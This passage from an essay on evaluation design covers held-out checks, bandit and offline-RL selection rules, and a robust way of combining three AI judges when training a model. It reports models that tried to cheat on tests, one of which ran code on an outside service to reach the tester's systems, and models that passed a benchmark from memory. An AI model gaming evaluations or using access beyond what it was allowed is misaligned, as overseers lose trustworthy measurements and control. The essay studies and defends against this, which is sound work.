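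A held-out proxy therefore needs a different source of error as well as fresh data. *Helping or Herding?* found that a larger reward model trained on the same preferences is a poor choice. Human comparisons, or checks of an answer's factual claims against documents, are likely to fail differently from a panel of language models. A noisy check is fine if its errors are unrelated to the panel's. A person may often misjudge a single pair of answers, but 400 comparisons estimate the share of answers that people prefer to within about 2.5 percentage points.

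Every use of the held-out check weakens it. If the company picks the best of ten versions by their held-out scores, the selection effect returns, because the held-out proxy is now one of the measures used to choose. A check can serve for many rounds if the developers learn very little from each, as with the Ladder algorithm, but the final result should come from a check that nobody has used before.

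Keeping a check out of a capable model's reach is also becoming harder. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, collects several examples. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that one had run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. A model may also be able to pass a check from memory, without breaking into anything. Before OpenAI dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. The solutions came from public software, so models could have seen them in training.

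### When the best score should count

Best-of rules are right in at least three situations. One is when the numbers are valid bounds, as discussed earlier.

Allowing a choice of measures also makes sense when any one of them is sufficient. A university may accept any one of three English exams because passing one shows that a student knows enough English. Requiring all three would mostly test whether the student can afford the fees. The exams have to be about equally demanding, or the easiest will set the standard. The number of exams a student tries also matters, since each is another chance to pass by luck. The university could ask for a list of attempts or set slightly higher pass marks.

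The last is exploration, when someone can test an optimistic estimate and correct it. Suppose a company has two ways of answering customers' questions and records whether each customer's problem was solved. Method X has solved 60% of 100 problems, and method Y has solved 50% of 10. Y might be better, since ten cases say little. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, study a rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), which always tries the option with the highest value of

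$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's average so far, $n_i$ is how often it has been tried, and $t$ is the total number of tries. This scores each option by the most favourable value that the data still allow.

| | Average | Tries | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.60 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Method Y | 0.50 | 10 | 1.47 | −0.47 |

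The rule picks Y. If Y keeps solving half of the problems, its bonus shrinks, and after about 48 more tries the rule goes back to X. Those tries left about five more problems unsolved than X would have, but the company now knows much more about Y. Auer and colleagues prove that the total loss from trying worse options grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries.

If the company has to choose using existing data and can't experiment, nothing will correct a mistake about Y, so it should compare the least favourable values, which favour X. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) shows that with fixed data, a pessimistic method's loss depends on how well the data cover the best course of action. Gaps elsewhere in the data can lead other methods to choose an option that only looks good, but they do little harm to a pessimistic method. However, if Y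 is better, a pessimistic company may never discover it.

Optimism is safe because the feedback comes from the target, or something close to it. Here the company finds out whether the customer's problem was solved. If it tried answers that judge C liked and then asked C how they had done, a mistaken score of 9 would go uncorrected.

### Rebuilding the three-judge measure

The company's original rule gives each answer the highest of its three scores. The redesign below uses invented numbers, and another company would need different ones.

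1. **Look for the tricks first.** Manheim calls this *pre-gaming*: before adopting a metric, imagine how people would cheat it. The company writes answers with padding, confident nonsense and stock opening phrases, and sees which judges fall for them. It repairs or replaces any judge that fails badly, and checks that each one passes some answers known to be good.

2. **Put the judges on one scale.** People score 200 reference answers and give them an average of 6. Judge A also averages 6 on these, B averages 5.5 and C averages 7.5. The company therefore adds 0.5 to B's scores and subtracts 1.5 from C's. The running example's 6, 5 and 9 become 6, 5.5 and 7.5. This removes C's general generosity, but not a weakness for some particular kind of answer.

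3. **Change the combining rule.** The new score is the median, but never more than two points above the lowest score:
$$M = \min\big(\text{median},\ \text{lowest} + 2\big).$$
Like the output floor, this is a worst-of rule with some slack. One fooled judge can't raise the median far, and the cap limits the gain from fooling two.

| Answer | Scores from A, B and C | Adjusted scores | Old measure | New measure |
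|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 6, 5, 9 | 6, 5.5, 7.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Bad, fools C | 3, 2, 10 | 3, 2.5, 8.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Bad, fools B and C | 3, 9, 10 | 3, 9.5, 8.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Bad, fools all three | 9, 9, 10 | 9, 9.5, 8.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Good, but B is too harsh | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2.5, 7.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

The last two rows show the weaknesses of the new rule. It can't detect a trick that works on every judge, and it ranks a good answer that B scores too low below a bad one that two judges score too high. People should review a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree, so that they can tell the company whether B needs repair.

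4. **Commit to the rule.** Before training, the company gives an outside evaluator a dated record of the judges' versions, the adjustments, the formula and the harness. The evaluator writes the final test questions and keeps them.

5. **Run a held-out check during training.** At intervals, people compare answers from the current version with answers from the version at the previous check, on 400 questions. Training continues only if they prefer the current version at least 217 times. A version that is no better has about a 5% chance of passing, one that people prefer 60% of the time almost always passes, and one that they prefer 55% of the time passes only 64% of the time. The training team hears "continue" or "stop" and nothing else. At five minutes a comparison, each check takes about 33 hours of work.

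6. **Test the final version once.** The company picks one version by its panel score, and the evaluator tests it on the unseen questions with new raters. People also tend to like long, confident answers, so for some of the questions the evaluator checks each factual claim against a source instead of asking which answer people prefer.

7. **Publish the rest.** The report gives all three judges' scores, the combined score, the evaluator's result, and the number of versions the company trained and tested. The evaluator can confirm its own result but has to take the company's word for the number of versions.

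If a version fails the held-out check while the panel's score is still rising, the company should go back to the last version that passed and read the answers whose scores have risen most since then. It should add any new trick it finds to the collection from step 1 and use fresh questions for the checks in the next round of training.
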